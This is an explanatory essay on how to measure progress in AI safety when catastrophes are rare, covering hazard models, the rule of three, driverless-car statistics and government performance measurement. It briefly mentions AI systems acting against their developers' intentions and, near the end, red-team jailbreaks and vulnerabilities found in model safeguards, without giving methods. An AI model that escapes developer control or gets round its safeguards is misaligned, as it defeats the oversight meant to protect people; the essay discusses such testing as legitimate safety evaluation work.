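# Measuring progress on AI safety when the harms are rare and catastrophic

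## What would count as progress when the aim is that nothing happens?

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People in the field test AI models (the trained programs behind products such as chatbots) for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse certain requests, study their inner workings and draft rules for the companies that build them. Some of this work deals with everyday faults, such as wrong medical advice. Some aims to prevent catastrophes, and the usual ways of judging success don't work for it, because in most years no catastrophe happens even if the work is failing.

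### The harms, and why a yearly count is no use

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) synthesises the evidence on general-purpose AI under a mandate from the nations that attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley in the United Kingdom. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The catastrophes that most concern safety researchers fall under malicious use and malfunctions. Someone might use a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon and kill a great many people. Attackers might use AI to break into enough computer systems to shut down power or hospitals across a region. People might also lose control of AI systems that act against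 their developers' intentions.

Two people with the same facts could count different numbers of catastrophes, because the total depends on how they define one. The 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy, since replaced, set the threshold at devastation on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition covered only events that an AI model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that several models might together cause a disaster that none of them would cause alone, and that AI might contribute indirectly, for example by setting off an arms race. She also asks what justifies a threshold of 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000.

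Even with an agreed definition, counts of harms would be poor guides to progress. Attacks with weapons of mass destruction are so rare that the number in which AI helped would be zero in nearly every year, whether safeguards were good or bad. Cyberattacks are common, but most are thefts and extortion at single organisations, so their number is a weak indicator of how close the world is to a regional blackout. It is also hard to establish that an attack would have failed without AI. Counting is least useful for loss of control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how to regulate the pace of AI, treats loss of control as irreversible. If it is, the count would stay at zero until it was too late to act on it.

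Researchers therefore need to measure risk, which *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends expressing as severity times likelihood. A 1 percent yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people comes to 100 expected deaths a year, the same as ordinary faults that steadily kill 100 people a year. A statistics office would notice the steady deaths within months, but in 99 years out of 100 it would have no deaths from the rare event to count.

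### From a budget to an attack that does not happen

Nobody can observe the risk directly, so people judging safety work look at the steps that are supposed to reduce it. A *results chain* lists these steps in order, from the resources to the result that matters, along with the assumptions that connect them.

Imagine a laboratory whose managers fear that its chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. They spend $5 million and hire ten people to reduce the risk. The money, the staff and the computing power they use are *inputs*, the resources that go into safety work. The team builds a filter, a smaller model that checks each request and draft answer and blocks those that would help with a dangerous pathogen. The filter is an *output*, something the work directly produces. Once the filter is on, fewer dangerous requests succeed. This is an *intermediate outcome*, a change that the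 outputs bring about on the way to the goal. If some of the people behind those requests would otherwise have built a weapon, an attack is now less likely. The *outcome*, the result that matters in itself, is fewer or less severe catastrophes.

Governments have long used chains of this kind. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Performance Measurement Challenges and Strategies* (2003) follows a job-training scheme from dollars, to classes taught, to people who can support themselves. The terms vary between organizations. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) uses "impacts" for what AI researchers would call the outcome, and "outcomes" for the intermediate changes.

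Every link in the chain rests on an assumption that may be false. Ten people and $5 million may yield a filter too slow to use. A working filter may miss requests in a rare language, or requests that a user has split into innocent-looking parts. A person whom the filter blocks may turn to another company's model or to a textbook, or may have been unable to produce the weapon even with a full answer. The last possibility is plausible. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary, notes that the report finds substantial uncertainty about how far AI capabilities raise the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing such weapons. The laboratory also has less control further along the chain. Its managers decide what to spend and build, influence which requests succeed, and have hardly any say over who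 attempts an attack.

Even the intermediate outcome is hard to observe, because the laboratory cannot count the dangerous requests that its filter fails to recognise in real use. So the team writes 500 dangerous requests of its own and records the share that the chatbot answers. That share is a *proxy measure*, a measurable stand-in for a result nobody can observe directly. Kasirzadeh describes Anthropic's whole 2023 policy as a model for inferring an unobservable variable, catastrophic risk, from test results, capabilities and the conditions of use. She judges such inferences by reliability and validity, two standards from the social sciences. A reliable measure gives consistent results, so two teams of testers using the 500 requests should arrive at about the same share. For the measure to be valid, it must also reflect what it stands for, which here requires that the test requests resemble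 those of a real attacker. If the engineers tuned the filter on the same 500 requests, the score could be excellent and perfectly repeatable but nearly useless as a measure of how the chatbot responds to real attackers.

A failure rate also has to be read alongside *exposure*, the amount of activity in which a failure could occur, such as the number of requests. Suppose that 10,000 dangerous requests reached the chatbot last year and 2,000 of them, or 20 percent, succeeded. This year the filter brings the rate down to 10 percent, but the chatbot has gained users and receives 30,000 dangerous requests. Now 3,000 succeed, which is 50 percent more than last year even though the failure rate has halved.

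The right unit of exposure depends on the harm. Gan borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom between state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, and step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard builds up with each month of use, while step hazard builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. A company that takes twice as long to make the same advance doubles the time it is exposed to state hazard but does not change the step hazard. A failure rate per request would not capture step hazard.

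The last term is the *counterfactual*, which means what would have happened without the safety work. *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary from the US Government Accountability Office, defines an impact evaluation as one that estimates the counterfactual. For the filter, the proper comparison is between this year with the filter and the same year without it. If the laboratory would have bought a commercial filter anyway, the team deserves credit only for the difference between the two filters.

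### Three claims that go by the name of progress

When a laboratory's director announces progress against biological attacks, she may mean that the risk is lower than it was last year (the trend claim), lower than it would have been without the laboratory's work (the effect claim), or below a level that society is prepared to accept (the threshold claim).

The claims need different evidence. The trend claim needs only two readings from the same instrument, which can read too low as long as the error is the same in both years. The effect claim compares the actual world with a hypothetical one, but it may need only a ratio. Someone can claim that the filter halved the risk without knowing whether it fell from 2 percent to 1 percent or from 0.02 percent to 0.01 percent. The threshold claim needs the absolute level of risk and someone with the authority to say what level is acceptable.

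Economic models of AI risk help to show how the claims come apart. *Hazard*, in these models, is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes it the product of two factors:

hazard = (danger from the level and pace of capability) × e^(−S)

Here S is the accumulated stock of safety knowledge. Gan's model works the same way, and he measures knowledge by the protection it gives. Adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard at a given capability and pace, so we can count safety work in halvings and the growth of danger in doublings. The figures below are invented. For simplicity, they give the chance of an attack per year and hold its severity fixed.

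| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack with no safety work | 1% | 4% |
| Halvings that safety work provides | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of an attack as things stand | 0.5% | 1% |
| Level that the government accepts | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Over the year, models became more capable, and the chance of an attack without any protection rose from 1 percent to 4 percent. Safety teams used to remove half of that risk and now remove three quarters of it. The effect claim holds, because their work cut this year's chance of an attack from 4 percent to 1 percent. The trend claim fails, because the chance with protection has doubled from 0.5 percent last year. The threshold claim also fails, because the chance is ten times the threshold. Newspapers would very probably have had no attack to report in either year, since the chance of no attack was 99.5 percent and then 99 percent.

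Risk falls only if safety work reduces the hazard faster than rising capability increases it. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a year of safety research at the usual share of computing power multiplies the hazard by about 0.36. On that assumption, the hazard would still rise in a year when the underlying danger grew more than 2.8-fold. However, the 0.36 is a setting in a model, and as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

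OMB's Circular A-11 (2025) uses the term "external factors" for influences that an agency does not create but that affect the results it seeks. For a team that builds filters, the growth of AI capabilities is a large external factor. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to implement effective safeguards "a critical challenge" in a statement that appears in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

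A company's own decisions largely drive the growth of its models' capabilities, which makes it hard to say what effect its safety work had. The 4 percent in the table rests on the assumption that the company would have released the stronger model even without the safety work. Suppose instead that the directors approved the release only because the new filter existed. Without it, they would have kept last year's model on the market, at a risk of 0.5 percent. Compared with that outcome, the filter and the release it made possible together doubled the risk to 1 percent. The size of the effect also depends on how much safety work the comparison leaves out. If it leaves out only this year's additions and keeps last year's protection, the baseline is 2 percent rather than 4.

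Other combinations are possible. If a terrorist group breaks up for reasons unrelated to safety work, the trend claim can be true in a year when that work achieved nothing. If a risk rises from one in a hundred million to one in ten million, the trend claim is false, but the risk may still be well below the threshold.

### Who needs to know

Funders have to choose between projects, so they need the effect claim, stated per dollar. With a good estimate, they would move money to work that removes more risk for the same amount. A funder who looked only at the trend might see in the table that risk had doubled and close down the teams that had kept it from quadrupling.

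Governments need the threshold claim to decide which models may be built and sold, and on what conditions. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed that third-party assessors hold each leading company to a maximum existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), for example 1 percent a month. By Gan's arithmetic, that adds up to about 11 percent over a year. A regulator with a trustworthy measurement of this risk could permit development below the limit and slow it above.

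The regulator would also have to write the rule before finding out how much protection safety research provides, which determines how long a company needs to get under the ceiling. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the most advanced model, before any protection, is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety knowledge must halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety research, this takes about 17 months at the productivity he assumes. If research is only a little more than half as productive, it takes 30 months, which is all the time his scenario allows before a rival could catch up.

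A company's board has the narrower task of deciding whether to release a particular model and how much of the budget to give to safety. It sees the inputs and outputs better than any outsider. It also has a commercial interest in a reassuring answer. Kasirzadeh warns that a company might argue for a higher death toll in the definition of catastrophe so that its system is placed in a lower risk class.

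The public bears the risk and has the least information. People would use the answer to decide whether to trust these products, how to vote, and whether to press for stricter laws. They care about both the trend and the threshold, and they rely on what companies and governments choose to publish to judge them.

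## How much does a period without a catastrophe prove?

The public doesn't need a company or a government to tell it whether a catastrophe has happened. Voters who hear warnings for years and see no disaster may begin to doubt the warnings, and a company may cite the same years as a sign that its safeguards work. A few years without a catastrophe are evidence for both conclusions, but very weak evidence.

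### The rule of three

Suppose catastrophes strike at random, at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). At a rate of 10 percent a year, a decade passes without a catastrophe 37 percent of the time, so a clean decade would not be surprising. At 50 percent a year, the chance falls to 0.7 percent, and a clean decade would be good evidence that the true rate is lower.

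Statisticians commonly reject any rate that would give less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no catastrophes. At a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none over a period T is e^(−rT). This equals 0.05 when rT ≈ 3, so the highest rate not rejected is about 3/T.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

A regulator relying on the record alone would need 300 years without a catastrophe to confirm that the risk was below 1 percent a year. Even the much looser limit that the AI Futures Project gave as an example, 1 percent a month, would take 300 months without a catastrophe, or 25 years, to confirm. Such a record gives only an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. We would also expect ten years without a catastrophe if the true rate were one in a million.

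Bayes's theorem gives the amount by which the record should change someone's opinion of the risk. The new odds between two hypotheses equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the record's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Suppose a pessimist puts the rate of catastrophes at 2 percent a year and an optimist puts it at 0.1 percent. Five years without a catastrophe had a 90.5 percent chance if the pessimist is right and a 99.5 percent chance if the optimist is right. The ratio is only 1.1, so someone who started at 50–50 should now favour the optimist by 52 to 48. It would take about 120 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of ten to one. A single year with a catastrophe would favour the pessimist by a factor of about 20, enough to cancel nearly 160 years without one.

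Someone who starts by treating every rate of catastrophe as equally plausible gets a similarly modest result. After T years without a catastrophe, they should give even odds that the next T years will also pass without one.

### Detecting a halved rate

The 3/T rule applies to the threshold claim, that risk is below an accepted level. The trend and effect claims need evidence of a change, and random variation in the count can hide even a large change.

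Detecting a halved rate takes a period in which about 18 events would be expected at the old rate. Suppose a safety team knows the old rate exactly and decides in advance to announce success if it counts 11 or fewer events in such a period. If its work achieved nothing, it would still count that few about 5.5 percent of the time by luck. If its work halved the rate, the expected count would be 9, and the team would announce success 80 percent of the time. These figures roughly match the usual standards, which are a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance (the "power" of the test) of finding a real effect. Keeping false alarms strictly below 5 percent takes between 19 and 20 expected events.

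The team would have its answer in a month for a fault that users meet 18 times a month, but it would need 1,800 years for a catastrophe with an old rate of 1 percent a year. In practice the team would also have to estimate the old rate from an earlier period of the same length, so it would need roughly twice as many expected events. If fewer than three events would be expected at the old rate, the team could not show an improvement at the 5 percent level even if it saw none.

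### Failures that testing cannot reach

Software engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to control aircraft and other machines on which lives depend. Some of these systems were required to fail less than once in a billion hours or cycles of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement prompted the paper they submitted in 1990.

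In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to run software and wait for failures to confirm that its chance of failing during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Software that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours. A tester would wait about 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. One failure is also too few for a reliable estimate, and such systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

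Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models. They would find a bug, fix it, record how far the failure rate had dropped, and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, however, the target required a failure chance of about 3 in a million billion per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

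Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered testing, growth models, models of a system's internal structure, and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They could state the limits of each rigorously. Combining these kinds of evidence lets engineers defend a higher level of reliability, but not one in the one-in-a-billion range.

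The same problem arises for a chatbot, because so many people use it. If it answers a billion requests a day and society accepts a 1 percent yearly chance that one of the answers leads to a catastrophe, only about one answer in 36 trillion can do so. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. A system that receives one input a day in service, but can be tested on one every tenth of a second, would need only about 16 months of testing. Developers can likewise question a chatbot much faster than any one user does, although this helps only if the test questions resemble real use.

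### Driverless cars as a test case

Driverless cars show how much exposure it can take to demonstrate safety. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to travel to do so in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the report. The rule of three applies to miles as well as to years, so dividing 3 by this rate gives the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were at least as safe. That distance is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded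 that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before the cars went on sale.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has now nearly covered that distance with paying passengers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They were in 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. With expected counts this large, chance cannot explain the difference.

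Much of this evidence comes from Waymo itself, a limitation that Quartz (2026) noted, but independent researchers found a similar result. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and minor crashes that a human driver would not have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The researchers could not make the same comparison for other companies, which must report their crashes but not their mileage.

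It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so only a record with no deaths would come close to the 5 percent standard, and Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), Understanding AI's review of 78 serious crashes, includes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo as it turned into a parking lot, was thrown into the path of another car and died. Earlier, in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo's cars may not have been to blame for either death, but both count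 in this comparison because the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

With two deaths, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3 and the required distance grows to about 578 million miles. The fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026). It is adding about 50 million a quarter and, at that pace, would pass 578 million around the start of 2028. If nobody else has died in a crash with its cars by then, the company could claim a lower death rate than the national average, though that average covers roads that differ from the city streets its cars use. If its cars only halved the death rate, showing this would take about 1.65 billion miles, the distance over which 18 deaths would be expected at the national average rate.

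Zipper (2026) wrote *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* before the institute's analysis appeared. His title still holds for deaths, but the evidence on injuries now goes against it, at least in Waymo's case.

Cars reached this point because a company can collect evidence faster by putting more of them on the road, and because the milder harms are common enough to count. The rate of milder harms may or may not track the rate of the worst ones. For a catastrophe that would affect the whole world, we have only one world to observe, so the record grows by one year each year.

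### When the system keeps changing

All these calculations assume that the thing under observation stays the same. Strigini thought the RAND study's conclusion was right, but pointed out that its statistics assume that neither the car nor its pattern of use changes. Jones (2025) quotes his message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for system-safety engineers.

Waymo relaxes this assumption by pooling the miles of successive software versions. It argues that splitting them up would leave too few crashes for each version, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. Pooling measures how the service as a whole has performed, but it cannot show that next month's software is safe. Waymo approves releases through a different process, which includes tests against criteria it sets in advance.

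AI models change much more than car software, which keeps doing the same job. Suppose a company has gone five years without a catastrophe and has replaced its model every six months. If each model is different enough to need its own record, the current model's record covers at most six months. The 3/T rule then can't rule out a rate of six catastrophes a year.

The company might count releases instead of years if it thinks the danger lies mainly in the step to a stronger model (Gan's step hazard). Its ten releases without a catastrophe would rule out only a risk above 26 percent per release. This also assumes that every step was equally dangerous, and the next one may well be more dangerous.

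A long record is also weaker evidence when the danger has been rising. Suppose the hazard doubles every year, as in the previous section's invented example. If this year's rate is h, last year's was h/2, the year before's was h/4, and so on. However far back the record goes, these rates add up to no more than 2h. A century without a catastrophe is then worth no more than two years at the present level of danger, and it does not rule out a current rate of 1.5 catastrophes a year. The early years contain almost no information about the present because there was little danger then.

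Safety work might improve as fast as capabilities grow, which would make the old record a better guide. But the clean record doesn't show whether this is happening, and finding out would require other evidence about the safeguards.

### If a catastrophe would leave nobody to record it

Some philosophers have argued that a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for disasters that might kill everyone. People can only look back on a history that they survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the past look safer than it was. They wrote mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the reasoning would cover any threat of extinction.

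Ćirković and colleagues give the basic example of a volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the volcano would stay quiet on 500 and erupt on the other 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. Observers would then exist on 550 planets, and only 9 percent of these would have an eruption in their past. An observer who estimated the chance of an eruption from that frequency would put it too low by a factor of 5.5. The factor is larger for deadlier events, and it grows without limit for events that nobody could survive. For events of that kind, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates."

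Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, which he thinks leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors do find fewer past eruptions than the true rate would predict, but their long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel.

We can check the cancellation with numbers. Suppose the record covers eleven million-year periods and shows one eruption, which humanity survived. We can compare a high rate, with an eruption in half of all periods, to a low rate, with an eruption in one of every eleven.

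- Surviving all eleven periods is about 281 times more likely at the low rate.
- Given survival, a record with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times more likely at the high rate.
- Dividing the first number by the second leaves the low rate ahead by a factor of about 72.

If the eruptions had been harmless, one eruption in eleven periods would again favour the low rate by a factor of 72. The factor is the same because the 10 percent chance of survival appears in the calculation for both hypotheses and cancels out. On this reasoning, people can estimate the rate of deadly eruptions from how often they have occurred, just as they would estimate the bias of a coin from a series of tosses.

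Thomas also explains the appeal of the opposite view, the anthropic shadow argument, which treats humanity as if somebody had picked it out for having survived. Someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their long lives, because he chose them for their age. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a great deal. To test whether our own position distorts the evidence, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose existence never depended on it. She could have found a dead planet, so finding a living one is plainly evidence of a low rate of catastrophes. A human with the same records knows everything relevant that she knows, and Thomas sees no reason why being the human rather than the Martian should bear on how often volcanoes erupt.

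The dispute depends partly on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, and some philosophers hold that learning which person you are, out of all who might have existed, should shift your beliefs towards worlds with fewer people. That would undermine the comparison with a coin. Thomas replies that we should be able to reason about chances in the ordinary way without first having a theory of what to believe when you have no idea who you are. He expects this step to be among the most controversial. His argument seems the stronger of the two, because the factor of 5.5 describes the frequency survivors should expect if they already know the true rate, whereas they need to estimate the rate from the frequency they have found.

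The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for AI catastrophes that would kill thousands or even millions, because plenty of people would remain to record them. When survival is certain, the correction that Ćirković and colleagues propose disappears from their formula. The argument applies in full only to extinction. Even if Thomas is right that survival counts as ordinary evidence about extinction risk, it counts only for as long as the danger has existed, and five years of survival would not rule out a constant risk of 60 percent a year.

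## How do governments judge programmes meant to prevent disasters?

Every year governments pay for air marshals, reactor inspectors and border guards, and officials have to decide whether the money is doing any good. They can't wait 300 years for a record without disasters before they renew a budget. The United States has required federal agencies to measure their results since the 1990s, including some whose programmes succeed when no disaster happens.

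### Why the rules ask for outcomes

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA) required agencies to adopt strategic plans and measure their outputs and outcomes. Congress wanted agencies to focus less on money spent and procedures followed. Gilmour (2006), in *Implementing OMB's Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART)*, reports that after the law's first decade, congressional auditors found a steady supply of performance information but little demand for it among policymakers or managers.

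George W. Bush's administration tried to create that demand by linking the measures to the budget. Officials at OMB, the White House budget office, assessed about 1,000 programmes using the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a set of 25 to 30 questions. They scored the answers out of 100, with 20 points for purpose and design, 10 for planning, 20 for management and 50 for results. A well-run programme with a clear purpose could therefore score 50 without showing any results. If OMB didn't accept a programme's measures, it labelled the programme "results not demonstrated" instead of rating it. About half of programmes received that label at first, and about a quarter still had it in the fourth year.

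The Obama administration dropped PART, and Congress updated the 1993 law with the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010. OMB now sets out the requirements in its Circular A-11. Large agencies usually choose two to four priority goals that they can reach within about two years and report progress every quarter.

The reasons for preferring outcomes have changed little. In its 2003 paper on performance measurement, the US Office of Management and Budget argued that outcomes mean more to the public, and warned that managers tend to favour outputs because they control them and get the figures more often. Gilmour describes an office that paid compensation to injured federal workers and for years judged itself by how it processed their claims. When the Government Performance and Results Act made its managers choose an outcome, they chose working days lost to injury. They then began helping people return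 to work, which the office had not tracked before.

Every version of the rules has allowed agencies to use outputs in some cases. In 2003 OMB allowed them as yearly milestones when the result was many years away, as in the search for life on Mars. Circular A-11 lets an agency use intermediate outcomes when its effect on the final outcome is too small, or too hard to separate from other influences, for that outcome to serve as a goal. An agency that uses an output should have evidence that it is linked to the outcome or, failing that, a clear argument that it is.

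The link between what a programme measures and the harm it aims to prevent is sometimes obvious. OMB's *Examples of Performance Measures*, a collection of measures it considered exemplary, includes a demining programme that reports the area of land cleared and returned to use. Other programmes have to establish the link. A fund for wastewater plants used the number of disease outbreaks among swimmers as its outcome, but that count relied on voluntary reports and probably missed many cases. The fund's managers began developing a yearly measure of whether plants met their discharge standards, which they planned to link first to cleaner water and then to less disease.

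### When failure is not an option

In its 2003 paper, OMB discusses programmes "where failure is not an option", such as those against terrorism and nuclear accidents. The natural goal for such a programme is that no disaster happens. OMB objects that a programme with this goal passes every year until the disaster, whatever it costs and however close it comes to failing. Suppose two countries each go ten years without a reactor accident. In one, the emergency cooling never has to start. In the other, it starts four times, and once only the last of three pumps works. Both inspectorates meet the goal, regardless of how much they spend.

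OMB's remedy is to measure how well the prevention itself is working, using several proxies because one may not reveal a growing risk. If a terrorist has to get past three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten, all three fail together in one attempt in 1,000. If one safeguard decays until it fails half the time, the risk rises fivefold, to one in 200. An inspector who tests only the other two would see no change, and neither would anyone counting attacks. OMB therefore treats failure in any one safeguard as a sign of the overall risk, even though it would not cause a disaster by itself. OMB's example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which supplements its zero-accident goals with a limit on near misses.

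The programme also has to show how each proxy is connected to the disaster, for instance with a model. Without a model, good scores on all three safeguards could be misleading. If the safeguards share a power supply, a single power cut might disable them all, and the true risk could be far above one in 1,000. A model of the whole system would include the shared supply.

The Environmental Protection Agency used a model to measure the long-term harm to health from industrial chemicals because it couldn't count that harm directly. The agency took the quantity of each chemical that companies reported releasing, weighted it by toxicity, and modelled where the chemical went and how many people it could reach. It could then compare chemicals with each other and one year with another. The results could support a claim that risk was falling, but not that it had reached an acceptable level.

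Examiners at the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) have accepted measures only weakly linked to the disaster a programme is meant to prevent. Gilmour describes a Department of Energy programme that transports nuclear weapons. Nobody had ever stolen nuclear material in the United States, so a count of thefts would have looked perfect even if security was poor. The programme instead reported its agents' overtime, the mission hours it saved through better scheduling, and the numbers of its vehicles and agents. Vehicles and agents are inputs, and none of the four measures shows how hard it would be to steal a weapon. OMB approved them and rated the programme "moderately effective".

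The federal air marshals reported attacks on the flights they guarded, how many marshals met their training requirements, and how well they covered flights under a known threat. OMB rated the programme "results not demonstrated". Coverage of threatened flights seems more closely tied to preventing a hijacking than overtime is to preventing a theft, so how closely a measure is tied to prevention does not explain the two ratings.

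### Seizures and smuggling

OMB uses the Coast Guard's work against drug smuggling to show how a measure can improve while the problem gets worse. If smugglers send much more and the Coast Guard seizes somewhat more, its seizure figures look good although more drugs are reaching the country. With invented numbers, even the share seized can rise:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes shipped | 100 | 200 |
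| Tonnes seized | 20 | 50 |
| Share seized | 20% | 25% |
| Tonnes that get through | 80 | 150 |

OMB therefore prefers the last row, the volume entering the country, because it is closest to the programme's purpose. It admits that the Coast Guard only partly controls this volume. A manager judged on that row would have to explain why nearly twice as much got through in a year when her crews seized two and a half times as much. If smugglers would have shipped 200 tonnes in any case, the crews removed 50 tonnes this year and only 20 last year, so their effect grew even though more got through. The last row is also an estimate, because there is no record of what smugglers land.

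Deterrence can make the seizure figures misleading in the opposite direction. Suppose better patrols deter many smugglers, the rest ship only 60 tonnes, and the crews seize 9. Seizures have fallen by more than half and the share seized has dropped to 15 percent, but only 51 tonnes get through, the least of the three cases.

Managers of the State Department's border security programme saw the same problem when they considered counting the prohibited people they stopped. Good security would discourage such people from trying to enter, so the count would fall. According to Gilmour, they solved it by wording the programme's purpose as protecting the country "through improvements in consular programs, processes, and systems". They could then measure the improvements themselves, along with the number of days it took to issue a passport. OMB rated the programme "effective", though issuing passports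 quickly doesn't show that the programme would make it harder for terrorists to enter.

### What kind of agency is an AI safety institute?

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a way to predict which agencies will have this trouble. In *Bureaucracy* (1989) he asked whether an agency's managers can observe what their staff do (he called this outputs) and what changes in the world as a result. Managers at a tax office can see both, so Wilson called it a production organisation. Detectives work out of their supervisor's sight, but the supervisor can see whether they solve the case, which makes theirs a craft organisation. An army in peacetime is a procedural organisation, because its generals can watch the drills but can't find out whether they would win a war. Schools and diplomatic services are coping organisations, whose managers can't observe either the work or its results very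 well.

A government AI safety institute mostly resembles the peacetime army. Its director can see which models the staff tested, how they tested them and what they found, but not whether the tests prevented a catastrophe. Wilson thought that managers in this position come to care more about how their staff do the work than about whether the work achieves anything. Some of an institute's work is closer to diplomacy. Its staff try to persuade companies and ministers in private, and even the director may not know which conversations changed a decision.

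### What two institutes report about themselves

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has tested advanced AI models since November 2023. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director lists ten achievements, most of which are outputs (Beaumont, 2025). The outputs include more than 30 models tested, a first public report on trends in AI, free testing software, crisis exercises for officials and a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. Other achievements on the list, such as a stronger team, are inputs, as are the more than 100 technical staff that DSIT (2026) mentions in its annual report.

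A grant can be an output for the funder and an input for the researchers who receive it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute has announced funding for 60 projects on alignment (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend).

The figure of more than 30 models is a running total, so it can only go up. Beaumont used it in December 2025 and DSIT used it again in July 2026. Neither said how many advanced models companies released in the same period, so readers can't tell whether the institute is keeping up. The institute also doesn't fully control the count, because it depends on companies for access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that neither company would give the institute its new models to test. Anthropic had now declined twice in a month.

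The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains many numbers that resemble outcome measures, but they describe AI models. For example, AI performance in some areas is doubling every eight months, according to the report. Under Circular A-11, this would be a contextual indicator, which helps people interpret an agency's results but isn't itself a result.

Beaumont comes closest to reporting an intermediate outcome when he writes that the institute helped to fix critical vulnerabilities. Working with OpenAI and Anthropic, its testers found dozens of weaknesses in the companies' safeguards against biological misuse. A separate exercise with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Like the Coast Guard's seizures, these numbers are hard to interpret, because a high count could mean that the testers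 are good or that the systems have many vulnerabilities. Beaumont doesn't say how many of them the developers fixed.

A better candidate is the time that the institute's testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safety rules for many kinds of request. Computer Weekly reported that this time rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, although the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The rise is evidence that safeguards have improved, but it doesn't show that the institute caused the improvement, because the developers have safety teams of their own.

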